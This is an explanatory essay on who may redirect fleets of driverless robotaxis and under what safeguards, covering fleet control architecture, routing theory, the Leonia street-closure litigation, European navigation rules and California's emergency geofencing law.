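# Who May Reroute a Fleet of Automated Vehicles, and Under What Safeguards

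## How a whole fleet is redirected, and who can do it

A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. The operator, the company that runs a fleet of robotaxis day to day, keeps each vehicle in wireless contact with a control centre. A fleet command is a single instruction from that centre that can change where hundreds of vehicles go, whether they move, or what software they run. Most fleet commands are routine, sent because a parade closes a street, a creek floods an underpass, or engineers finish a new version of the map. But a mistaken or forged command reaches the vehicles by the same path as a sound one, and some public officials now have the legal power to make an operator send a fleet command.

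Waymo, the American market leader, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also gave an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would double the fleet in about ten weeks. In China, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange announcement, gives 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in more than 60 cities across 13 countries on 31 July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October, though 杨's (2026) summary of Baidu's third-quarter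 results, *百度Q3财报*, includes no fleet total.

What matters most for a fleet command is how many vehicles operate in the same city. Waymo does not publish this number, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reports Bloomberg's estimates from September 2026 of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Tech Brew put Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan at over 1,000 in spring 2026.

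### The parts of a fleet control system

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives the vehicle. It combines its sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, picks a path for the next few seconds, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor to follow that path. All of this happens inside the vehicle, many times a second, and most of it needs no network.

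Each vehicle receives its destination from a dispatch service, which matches trip requests to vehicles and sends idle vehicles to places where they can wait or charge. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's service handled about 51,000 rides a day in California alone in September 2026, and that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. This means that much of the time nobody is on board to notice a strange new destination or object to it.

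A routing service chooses the path a vehicle takes to its destination. Its map represents the city as a network of road segments, each with a weight, usually the expected travel time, and it looks for the path with the lowest total weight. There are two simple ways to change the route: raising a segment's weight, which makes vehicles avoid it when they have a decent alternative, or deleting the segment, which prevents the service from using it at all.

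The last two parts of the system are remote assistants, who help a vehicle from a distance when its software cannot resolve a situation, and over-the-air updates, which are new software sent to the vehicle wirelessly. Operators run routing, navigation and remote assistance on a central cloud, as Tech Brew noted, so a fault there can affect much of the fleet at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault in a shared system disables many vehicles together.

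### Remote assistance and remote driving

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how human agents assist its vehicles. The driving system sends a request, for example about an odd arrangement of traffic cones. An agent looks at live camera images and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, rewinds the footage if necessary, and answers that the cones close the left lane. The agent may also ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The driving system weighs the answer against its own sensor data and keeps control throughout.

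These agents respond only when a vehicle requests help and do not monitor the fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers for this reason, since dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio works as long as requests are rare and scattered, but it does not show that the agents could keep up if an event confused a few hundred vehicles at once.

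A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, describes what seven American companies told the senator about their practices. Only Tesla let its staff drive a vehicle remotely, at up to 10 miles an hour. In China, Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving, according to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes.

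Connection delay is the main technical reason to separate remote driving from remote advice. The senator's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle covers about four metres in that time. Advice about a lane closure can arrive later because the vehicle can wait for it. The office found no research or federal standard on how much later. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300.

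The line between advising a vehicle and driving it is less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo said that only its Event Response Team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, objects to the company's wording before the Senate, because a vehicle can always be "in charge" of driving while a human does some of it. This distinction matters more for licensing and liability than for fleet commands, since remote assistants and remote drivers each deal with one vehicle at a time, and seventy people cannot steer three thousand cars. Power over the whole fleet lies in the dispatch, routing and update servers, which have drawn much less political attention.

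### One instruction, from the control centre to the wheels

Operators publish little about how this chain works internally, and designs differ, so this section describes a typical arrangement. Suppose a gas leak closes six blocks and the operator wants its vehicles to stay away.

1. A supervisor outlines the six blocks on a digital map and marks them closed. A careful design checks that this employee's account carries permission to do so, and logs the name, the time and the area.
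2. The routing service deletes the streets inside the outline from its network and recalculates every route that crossed them. The dispatch service stops offering pick-ups there.
3. The server sends each affected vehicle its new route over the mobile network. Messages between Waymo's vehicles and its American assistance centres take a median of about 150 milliseconds one way, so on a similar connection an order could reach a city's whole fleet within seconds.
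4. The vehicle's computer checks the message's digital signature, a code that only the holder of the operator's secret key can produce. This is authentication, a check that an order comes from the body it claims to come from.
5. The driving system adopts the new route as its goal. It waits for a gap, changes lane and turns, converting the path into steering angle, braking and motor power. If a child steps into the road it brakes, whatever the route.
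6. The vehicle reports its position and confirms the new route. A vehicle in an underground garage may hear nothing, and keeps the old route until the connection returns.

The signature proves only that the message came from the operator's server. Before sending it, the operator has to confirm that the supervisor outlined the right six blocks and that the caller who reported the gas leak was really from the fire department, because no later step will check either.

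### Five kinds of fleet command

The mildest command is a route recommendation. The operator raises the routing penalty on some streets, and vehicles use them less. A vehicle still takes a passenger home if they live on one of those streets.

The operator can forbid an area outright by drawing a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that vehicles must stay outside (or, for a service area, inside). The routing service then offers no path across it. A passenger who lives in the closed area has to get out at its edge. If the rule is badly written, vehicles already inside when the boundary appears may have no permitted route.

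A command to leave an area gives each vehicle inside it a new destination beyond the boundary, which may cut a passenger's trip short or take the passenger somewhere unplanned. The command also creates traffic, because all the vehicles inside head for the same few exits at once. California's emergency orders to leave or avoid an area cover both this command and the geofence.

Whether stopping a fleet is safe depends on where the vehicles stop. When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. Pulling over to the kerb is the usual example. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the term, sets no minimum for how safe this state must be. Smith has pushed for four years to add one. On Smith's reading, a vehicle that pauses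 in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably lose its classification as highly automated (level 4) and count as level 3, which requires a human to be ready to take over.

Stopping is also the only fleet-wide action that can happen without anyone sending a command. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. A network failure can therefore have the same effect as an order to stop.

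A software update can change a vehicle more deeply than any other command, altering how it brakes, which maps it relies on and whose orders it accepts. It is also slower, since the vehicle must download and install it, and harder to reverse. An operator can cancel a geofence with another message, but a faulty update, like the one Jeep owners received in 2025, may damage the vehicle before anyone can send a correction.

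Who can do these things in practice, leaving aside who may, looks roughly like this:

| Fleet command | Operator | Manufacturer | Public official | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a route | Yes, through the routing service | Only if it supplies the map or the routing | By publishing traffic data, or by asking the operator | By feeding in false traffic data |
| Forbid an area | Yes, with a geofence | Yes, by limiting where the driving system will work | Through the operator | With access to the map server |
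| Order vehicles out | Yes, through dispatch | Only if it also runs dispatch | Through the operator | With access to dispatch |
| Stop vehicles | Yes | Yes, by disabling the driving system | Through the operator; on the street, one vehicle at a time | With server access, or by cutting the connection |
| Change software | Only with the manufacturer's help | Yes | Only by requiring the manufacturer to act | With the update server and its signing keys |

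Under California law, the manufacturer is the company that equips a vehicle with automated driving technology and holds the permit. Waymo is both manufacturer and operator, although riders in Austin and Atlanta book its vehicles through Uber. Elsewhere, different companies fill these roles. Pony AI developed its current models with the carmakers BAIC, GAC and Toyota, and it is expanding abroad by building up fleets with partners. The person who dispatches the vehicles and the person who holds the update keys may then work for different companies, possibly in different countries, and an official with an urgent order has to know which one to call.

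Senator Markey warned in a letter to the companies that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). For a company that works as Waymo describes, this probably overstates the danger from an intruder at the assistants' desks. Such an intruder could give bad answers to requests from one vehicle after another, and the driving system could reject some of those answers. An intruder who reached the dispatch or update servers would come much closer to the control Markey described.

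### The officer in the road

Road law has long let one person override the ordinary rules for everyone in sight. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, requires road users to promptly obey all instructions from authorized officials directing traffic. These instructions take precedence over signs, signals, road markings and traffic regulations. The officials must be easy to identify at a distance, day and night.

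The United States is not a party to the convention, but state codes contain much the same rule. California's *Vehicle Code section 21462* requires drivers to obey traffic signals "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", and also makes an exception for avoiding a collision. Section 2800 of the same code (California, 2024) makes it unlawful to willfully refuse a lawful order from a uniformed peace officer carrying out duties under the code.

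Both texts leave some judgment to the driver. The convention recommends that a raised arm should mean stop for everyone except drivers who can no longer stop with sufficient safety, and the driver judges whether that is so. The Californian offence covers only willful refusal of lawful orders. The convention, as adopted in 1968, also presupposed that a person would be there to decide, since Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since 2022 lets an automated driving system meet that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and national law.

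Even a single driverless vehicle strains this arrangement. The software may misread an officer's gestures, and an officer who wants the vehicle moved has no driver to talk to. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the vehicle, so a police officer with an urgent need has to reach the Event Response Team instead. After vehicles and police met at the scene of a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described remote supervision as weakest when people at the scene need something done immediately.

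None of these provisions mentions an order to a company about vehicles that the officer cannot see.

### One order and a thousand vehicles

Replacing a traffic officer's hand signals with a command to a whole fleet removes several unwritten protections. Drivers can see the officer's uniform, but a fleet operator receives only a message or a phone call. The officer also watches the result and sends cars another way if they back up around the corner. An official in an office who orders a district cleared may not learn of a jam until the news reports it.

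Human drivers also respond to a diversion in more varied ways than robotaxis do. If three hundred drivers hear on the radio that they should avoid a bridge, some will miss the message, some will ignore it and some will take a back street they know. Navigation apps have reduced this variety but not eliminated it. Three hundred robotaxis with the same software and map tend to choose the same detour. Even a routing service that uses live traffic data can send them all down the same street if it recalculates every route in the first few seconds, while that street is still empty.

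The vehicles also cannot be relied on to catch a bad order. Every company told Senator Markey's office that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Yet the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. That error concerned an object directly in front of the vehicle's cameras, whereas the sensors cannot establish whether a district needs clearing or whether the exit road is about to flood.

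A worked illustration, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the scale. An operator diverts 300 vehicles onto one street, and they arrive evenly over 10 minutes. Beyond its usual traffic, the street has spare capacity for 600 vehicles an hour, or 10 a minute. Vehicles arrive at 30 a minute and leave at 10, so the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 200 after ten minutes. Arrivals then cease, and the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear. The first vehicle waits hardly at all and the last waits 20 minutes, for an average delay of 10. In general, if *N* vehicles arrive over *T* minutes and the spare capacity is *c* vehicles a minute, then, whenever *N* is larger than *cT*,

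average delay = (*N* − *cT*) / 2*c*

which here is (300 − 100) / 20 = 10 minutes.

The total is 3,000 vehicle-minutes of delay. If the robotaxis share a lane with ordinary traffic, the total stays the same, but part of it falls on drivers who received no order. This figure underestimates the delay because a queue of 200 vehicles in one lane, at seven or eight metres per vehicle, would be about a kilometre and a half long. It would run back through several junctions and block the cross streets, an effect the formula does not include. The 300 vehicles are also only about a quarter of Waymo's estimated fleet in San Francisco.

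The average delay depends heavily on the details of the order. If the operator redirects 300 vehicles over 10 minutes, the average delay is 10 minutes. Over the same period, it falls to 2.5 minutes with 150 vehicles and rises to 25 with 600. Splitting the 300 evenly between two such streets also reduces the average delay to 2.5 minutes. If the operator releases the 300 over 30 minutes instead, no queue forms.

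So whoever gives the order needs to know *c*, the room left on a particular street at a particular hour, which is hard to determine. A city may have traffic counts but not know where the robotaxis are about to go. An operator knows its own vehicles' routes, but not those of a rival fleet or of human drivers who have just seen the same street suggested on their phones.

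## Routing to relieve congestion: Leonia's street closures and Europe's navigation pilots

Most of the time there is no emergency, and an authority's only reason to redirect traffic is congestion. The case for allowing this rests on an old result in road economics that drivers as a group can spend more time travelling than necessary when each picks the quickest route.

### Free choice and the best split

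The usual example comes from the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. Two roads join a suburb to a city. The ring road takes 60 minutes however many people use it. The shortcut takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do.

The shortcut is never slower than the ring road, so drivers who choose freely all end up on it, and every trip takes 60 minutes. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching alone. Now suppose an authority sends only a share *x* of the drivers down the shortcut. The average trip, in minutes, is

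60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*)

which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes, the other half take 60, and the average is 45. This is the system optimum, and it does not hold by itself. Anyone on the ring road could save nearly half an hour by moving to the shortcut, so something has to keep them where they are.

The idea of taxing people for the costs they impose on others goes back to Pigou's work of 1920, as the European Environment Agency (2022) notes. Here, a toll on the shortcut equal to the value of half an hour of a driver's time would make the two roads equally attractive when traffic is split in the best way. But with the toll included, drivers would be no better off than before. The whole gain would be in the toll revenue, which would benefit them only if the authority spent it well or returned it to them.

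In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that on any road network, however complex, where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic, the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Pigou's two roads reach that limit exactly (60/45).

To prove the 4/3 bound, let each road carry traffic *f* under free choice and *g* under the best split, with travel times *af* + *b* and *ag* + *b*. Under free choice every driver is already on a quickest route, so if travel times stayed fixed, moving everyone to the best-split routes could not reduce the total. The free-choice total *F* is therefore no more than the sum of *g*(*af* + *b*) over all roads. That sum exceeds the best possible total *S* by the sum of *ag*(*f* − *g*). Since *g*(*f* − *g*) is never more than *f*²/4, the excess is at most *F*/4.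 So *F* ≤ *S* + *F*/4, which gives *F* ≤ 4*S*/3.

On real roads, travel time hardly changes as traffic builds up and then climbs steeply near capacity. The delay formula that American planners commonly use contains a fourth power. If the shortcut took 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers using it, drivers choosing freely would still all take it and spend 60 minutes. The best split would have two thirds of drivers arriving in 12 minutes and one third in 60, for an average of about 28. Both the possible gain and the inequality are larger than in the straight-line case.

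Rerouting can also make some drivers worse off, which Pigou's example doesn't show. His drivers sent to the ring road still take 60 minutes, as they did before, while others get a faster trip. Suppose the ring road took 65 minutes instead. With free choice, everyone would still take the shortcut and spend 60 minutes. The split with the lowest average travel time would send 46% of drivers to the ring road. This would cut the average to about 47 minutes, but those drivers' trips would take five minutes longer than before.

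A further problem is that when an authority controls only some of the vehicles, other drivers can cancel out its rerouting. Suppose the ring road takes 40 minutes regardless of traffic. When drivers choose freely, two thirds take the shortcut, which then also takes 40 minutes. If the authority orders a robotaxi fleet, a tenth of all traffic, onto the ring road, the shortcut speeds up and human drivers switch to it until both roads take 40 minutes again. Travel times don't improve until the fleet makes up more than a third of all traffic. Even then, only people outside the fleet benefit. If the fleet is half of all traffic, its passengers take 40 minutes and everyone else takes 30.

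### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small borough about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had cut through it for decades. By January 2018, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), navigation apps such as Waze were regularly sending thousands of cars a day into the town, whose police chief, Tom Rowe, had 18 officers. Users wanted the quickest way to the bridge, and the apps found it for each of them.

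In December 2017 Leonia's council voted to close streets at rush hour to anyone who neither lived in the borough nor had a destination there. Brasuell (2018), in *Road Closures and Lawsuits*, puts the number at about 60 residential streets. In January the council added a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail, according to the judge who later heard *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018).

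Waze changed its app to show the closures, and Rowe told the Butler Eagle that the company had been "extremely helpful and extremely cooperative". The borough's attorney later said that Leonia never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. Any effect the closures had therefore came from road signs and an edit to a private company's map, both of which human drivers could ignore. If an operator had made the same edit to a robotaxi fleet's map, every vehicle would have avoided the closed streets from the start.

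The closures also kept out people the town wanted. Local businesses complained that they were losing customers, and within a month Leonia was preparing clearer signs, WNYC reported in *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). Visitors were exempt, but a driver who passed a sign or saw the street marked as off limits on a map could easily miss the exemption.

Jacqueline Rosa, who lived in nearby Edgewater and drove through Leonia to get home, sued on 30 January, claiming a right to travel on public roads. The state's Department of Transportation joined the case in June. On 30 August, Judge Peter Bariso struck the ordinances down on the narrower ground that Leonia had not obtained state approval. New Jersey law requires the state transportation commissioner to approve any municipal traffic rule that affects a state road. This covers restrictions at a junction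 with a state highway or within 500 feet of one, and restrictions further away if the resulting queue reaches back to within 500 feet. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, which is a state road.

The judge also ordered Leonia to take down its signs and notify Waze and the other apps, which were still showing the streets as off limits, CBS News reported. Rosa planned to write to the companies and enclose the court order "so they know to redo their maps". For about seven months, a closure that the town had no authority to impose had affected the routes on people's phones. After a court voids an ordinance, the old restriction stays in a digital map until somebody tells the company that maintains it.

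Leonia asked Judge Bariso to let it keep at least the closures that did not touch Grand Avenue. He refused in October 2018, reasoning that closing only the few remaining streets would not serve the purpose of reducing traffic. He added that no New Jersey statute lets a town create "no through" streets. He also found that keeping the closures would harm the many drivers passing through more than lifting them would harm residents, who would only have to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier.

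By then the council had already tried again, passing two ordinances on 17 September. One closed 40 roads for up to nine hours a day, and the other, which needed state approval, covered 20 more (Olohan, *Street fight moves back to court room*). A lawyer for the neighbouring city of Englewood came to the meeting to object. The dispute lasted until April 2022, when an appeal court upheld the commissioner's rejection of the replacement ordinances (Superior Court of New Jersey, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, 2022).

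The commissioner had found that Leonia relied on a 1998 report and had no certification from its engineer, and that the closures would create new hazards. Surprisingly, the state's traffic counts did not indicate that the rush-hour congestion came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. If that is right, the town had misidentified the cause of its congestion. But the court deferred to the commissioner's expertise and did not do its own comparison of the state's counts with Leonia's, so the ruling does not settle whether the police chief was wrong about the apps. The best evidence was probably the navigation companies' records of the routes they had recommended.

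### Coordinated advice in four European cities

While Leonia tried to keep drivers out, the European project SOCRATES 2.0 tried to get public authorities and navigation companies to give drivers the same advice. Its partners included the Dutch national road authority Rijkswaterstaat, the Flemish government, the map and navigation companies TomTom, HERE and Be-Mobile, and the carmaker BMW. They ran pilots with 9,000 road users in Amsterdam, Antwerp, Copenhagen and Munich, according to NDW, the Dutch road-traffic data organisation.

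Partners only shared data at the simplest level of cooperation, worked from a common picture of the traffic at the next, and coordinated their services at the highest. Coordination required new institutions. A "strategy table" of public and private partners agreed on the goals, a network monitor combined everyone's data, and a network manager asked the companies to send drivers along particular routes.

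An independent assessor then checked what the companies had done. *Assessor* (Rodrigues, Huisken and colleagues, 2021) describes the weekly reports that navigation companies filed during the Amsterdam pilot, which gave the number of drivers who received advice, the number who changed route, and the company's reasons for accepting or rejecting each request. The assessor could see commercially sensitive figures and pass on only what each company had agreed to share. All four writers worked for the project or its partners, which is a reason to discount their praise for the role somewhat. But the design addresses a real problem, because a city cannot tell whether its request helped without data that a company would rather not show its competitors.

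The best figures on compliance come from Antwerp, where drivers can cross under the Scheldt through the Kennedy tunnel, which is often congested, or the Liefkenshoek tunnel, which normally has a toll. When the traffic manager activated the scheme, Be-Mobile's app identified users heading for the Kennedy tunnel and calculated their trip through the Liefkenshoek. If the detour was not much longer, the app offered a voucher for free passage. SOCRATES2.0's *Be-Mobile's End User Services in the SOCRATES 2.0 Project* reports that the service reached almost 8,000 users. The app offered a voucher on 78% of relevant trips, drivers accepted 88% of the offers, and 69% of those who accepted avoided the Kennedy tunnel. Multiplying these rates gives a diversion rate of 47% among targeted drivers.

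That is a high rate for voluntary advice, but the drivers did not have to pay the toll and the detour was short. Be-Mobile calculated the figure itself without a comparison group, so it includes drivers who would have avoided the tunnel anyway. The effect on the city would be far smaller than 47% suggests. The company estimates that if the app reached 5% of the traffic heading for the Kennedy tunnel, it could divert about 2.5% of that traffic.

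Other pilots left more of the decision to drivers or companies. In Munich, BMW's server sent a message to the car asking whether the driver wanted an alternative route (SOCRATES2.0's *BMWs end user services in the SOCRATES project* (2021)). At Amsterdam's arena, the traffic centre could send visitors to a different car park while they were on the way. Be-Mobile's app automatically changed the destination to the new car park, but it calculated its own fastest route instead of using the one the authorities had proposed. Although Be-Mobile had joined the project, it kept to the principle that its customers should get the quickest trip.

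The pilots did not show that coordination reduces congestion. *Impact of stakeholder cooperation for centralized route guidance* (Calvert, van den Burg and Taale, 2025) calls the results inconclusive, mainly because of practical limits on how the partners carried out the trials. The pandemic also reduced use of the Antwerp service. The paper describes another field study, around Amsterdam, with 20,000 participants, that did not significantly improve traffic flow. Its evaluators concluded that too few drivers took part and that most of the benefit went to drivers outside the scheme, as the two-road example would predict.

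A British trial of in-car messages had similar success with individual drivers. About one in three changed their behaviour, according to Transport for West Midlands' *M6toll VVMS System Final Report*, and some used the app less after receiving messages they thought irrelevant or wrong.

Calvert and colleagues tested the SOCRATES framework in a computer model of Milan's ring roads. They compared no coordination with a voluntary scheme, in which some navigation companies keep offering their own fastest routes, and with compulsory participation. Closer cooperation and higher compliance reduced delays and total travel time the most. When they added connected automated vehicles that always follow the guidance, the benefit grew with the share of such vehicles. Because the model assumes this compliance, it does not test whether passengers would accept the detours.

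### What European law requires of navigation services

SOCRATES 2.0 depended on companies volunteering, but since 1 January 2025 European Union law has required some cooperation from all of them. Under Delegated Regulation 2022/670, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2022), providers of real-time traffic information "shall process and include" three kinds of official data in their services, at no extra cost to users: traffic regulations and restrictions, traffic circulation plans, and temporary traffic management measures. A circulation plan is a permanent scheme for guiding traffic around a recurring problem, while a temporary measure deals with a particular disturbance. The duty applies only when the authority has published the data in machine-readable form through the national access point, the country's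 single portal for traffic data.

"Process and include" could mean that an app need only display a city's preferred route next to its own faster one, or that it must change the route it recommends. Neither reading obliges a driver to follow the plan. The regulation's preamble supports both readings. One recital says services should "reflect the priorities of road authorities", which suggests a change in the recommendation. Another says companies should reuse the data so that road users have access to the relevant information, which a notice on the screen would satisfy.

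Enforcement is light. National authorities may ask a company to declare, with evidence, that it complies, and they must check a random sample of these declarations. Companies must report errors they find in official data without delay, and correct or withdraw information as soon as possible after a restriction changes. An equivalent rule in New Jersey would have required Waze to reopen Leonia's streets on its map once the authorities published the change, even without a letter from Rosa.

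Authorities have duties too, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2661* (2023), which revised the Intelligent Transport Systems Directive. Countries had until 21 December 2025 to write it into national law. Where circulation plans exist for major roads and designated cities, countries must make new and updated ones available in digital form by 31 December 2028. The same deadline applies to temporary traffic management measures, but only on the trans-European road network. The directive does not require any city to draw up a plan. For the next two years, many navigation companies will have to include circulation plans that authorities are not yet required to publish.

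The directive's preamble also warns that "intentionally false information" could lead vehicles into dangerous manoeuvres. In an unforeseen emergency, if national measures would be too slow, the Commission may suspend obligations or impose other countermeasures for up to eight months.

It is less clear whether a robotaxi's own routing service falls under these rules. The regulation defines a provider as one that gives real-time traffic information to end-users, meaning road users who have access to the service. An operator that plans routes on its own servers and tells the passenger only the arrival time arguably provides no such information. If it buys its traffic data from a navigation company, that company has the duty, but the operator can still choose what to do with the data. These rules may therefore not require robotaxis to receive a traffic plan, even though robotaxis are the vehicles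 most certain to carry it out.

### Advice that nobody on board can refuse

A human driver can easily tell advice from orders. The driver can legally ignore a route suggested by an app, but can be fined for ignoring a closed-road sign put up with proper authority. The European rules also require the company behind the app to pass on the authority's message, though the driver remains free to disregard it.

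In a robotaxi, the operator decides whether to follow a recommended route. Once its routing service accepts a recommendation, the vehicle follows it, and a passenger who knows a better way cannot take over the steering. Human drivers give some protection against a bad plan because they don't all respond the same way. In Antwerp, about half did not divert. A fleet lacks this protection unless the operator monitors the detour and has the right to stop following it.

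For this reason, an official request to a fleet operator should state whether it is advice or an order, and what legal power it rests on. Otherwise, an email from a transport department could have the same effect as a road closure without the notice or approval that Leonia's closures needed. If the request is advice, the operator has chosen the route and should expect to answer to its passengers for the delay.

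### Who takes the longer trip

The most direct objection to system-best routing is that it delays some people to save others time. Supporters reply that free choice also delays people without their consent, because each driver who takes a shortcut slows everyone behind. This answers the complaint that the authority is interfering with a fair arrangement, but it leaves open who should be sent on the longer route.

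For regular commuters, taking turns works fairly well. In Pigou's example, a driver who uses the ring road every other day averages 45 minutes instead of 60. Robotaxi passengers are a changing group, so an operator would have to spread detours over many trips or compensate the passengers affected, perhaps with a lower fare. Antwerp similarly limited the length of the detour and waived the toll for those who accepted it. These schemes do little for someone on the way to a hospital. An exemption for urgent trips would help, but the operator or the city would then have to know why people are travelling or rely on what they say.

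Rerouting only the vehicles that reliably comply raises a different fairness problem, because robotaxi passengers would take the longer trips while people in private cars used the emptier road. Calvert and colleagues cite a warning that navigation companies in a coordinated scheme may lose customers to those outside it. Compulsory participation would put the companies on an equal footing, which is a good argument for it. But it would still leave passengers unequal, because a human driver can ignore the app's advice and a robotaxi will not. A toll on every vehicle using the crowded road would be fairer, although it would burden poorer drivers more unless the authority returned the money.

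People who live along the roads have another complaint, since average travel time doesn't measure the effects of traffic on them. Leonia acted over safety as well as congestion, according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. The suggestion in Bariso that residents could leave a few minutes earlier addresses their own delay, but not the danger or noise of commuter traffic outside their homes. A routing service can account for these harms by adding a penalty to residential streets. The size of that penalty is a political question, because it sets how many minutes of commuters' time a quiet street is worth, and an engineer shouldn't settle it without public discussion.

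Towns would say that they should set that number themselves because they know their own streets, but the cars they turn away go elsewhere, and neither Englewood's residents nor Rosa could vote in Leonia. New Jersey law addresses this by requiring notice to neighbouring towns, and state approval when a rule affects a state road. These requirements protect outsiders, but the legal test for approval is "safety and the expedition of traffic", which gives little weight to a town's wish for peace and quiet. The European directive leaves the content of circulation plans to the competent authorities, so a city there has more freedom to favour its residents.

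On balance, the New Jersey procedure seems the better model for orders to fleets, provided that the reviewing body considers residents as well as traffic flow. A town could propose a restriction, but a body answerable to both the town and its neighbours would have to approve it before any operator changed its map. Leonia's second attempt took more than three years to reach a final decision, and a quicker one would have been better for everyone. Still, waiting for approval is usually tolerable when the harm is a few more weeks of traffic jams, though not in a wildfire. California's emergency orders to leave or avoid an area don't require that wait.

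## California's emergency orders to leave or avoid an area

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers in California have been able to order a whole robotaxi fleet out of an area with one message. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, part of a 2024 law called AB 1777, gives them this power. They don't need outside approval first, whereas New Jersey's transportation commissioner had to approve Leonia's closures. The company that receives the order has two minutes to act.

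The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, attributes the law mainly to vehicles that stopped in the wrong place. San Francisco's fire department reported more than 70 occasions in 2023 when an automated vehicle interfered with a fire or medical scene, according to a letter from the state firefighters' union reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Getting one stalled vehicle moved does not prevent others from arriving, but an order to the whole fleet can keep them out of the area.

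### Who may send an order, and what it must contain

The statutory term for the order is "emergency geofencing message". In FindLaw's text of the statute, this means a message that identifies a location and directs an automated vehicle to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The sender may identify the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description, and may use any of the "commonly available communication methods", so a phone call or an email would suffice.

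The officials who may send these orders include emergency dispatchers, first responders and all peace officers under the Penal Code, a category that covers campus police and game wardens as well as city police. The list is open, because the definition includes the words "but is not limited to". A company has two minutes to decide whether to comply with an order, and it cannot tell from the statute whether a water utility's duty engineer or a hospital's head of security may send one.

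An emergency is "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or reduce loss or damage to life, health, property or essential public services. A gas leak or a wildfire clearly qualifies, and a burst water main that cuts off a hospital probably does too.

Besides the location, the message must include an initial duration based on the official's reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official may extend the duration where necessary, and there is no maximum. The section requires only the order's duration to be reasonable, not the size of the area it covers. The official does not have to give a name, describe the emergency or suggest a way out. The section also does not explain how to call off an order early.

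Each message goes to one manufacturer. The Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that six companies had permission to test without a driver by June 2026. The section applies to test vehicles as well as paid services, so an official who wants every driverless vehicle out of a street has to know which companies operate there and contact each one. By contrast, Europe's traffic rules give each country a single portal for official data.

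The geofencing rule also covers driverless heavy trucks, although the section exempts them from some other requirements, such as the voice device described below. This coverage has mattered more since April 2026, when the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened California's roads to these trucks.

An official can notify a manufacturer in advance that they want to begin sending messages. The manufacturer then has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply whatever information the official needs. But the section does not require this step, so a message from an official who skipped it may be just as binding.

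### Two minutes to pass the order on

The manufacturer has two minutes after a message arrives to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". It meets this deadline by sending the command, but the vehicles may take much longer to leave, and the section sets no deadline for them to do so.

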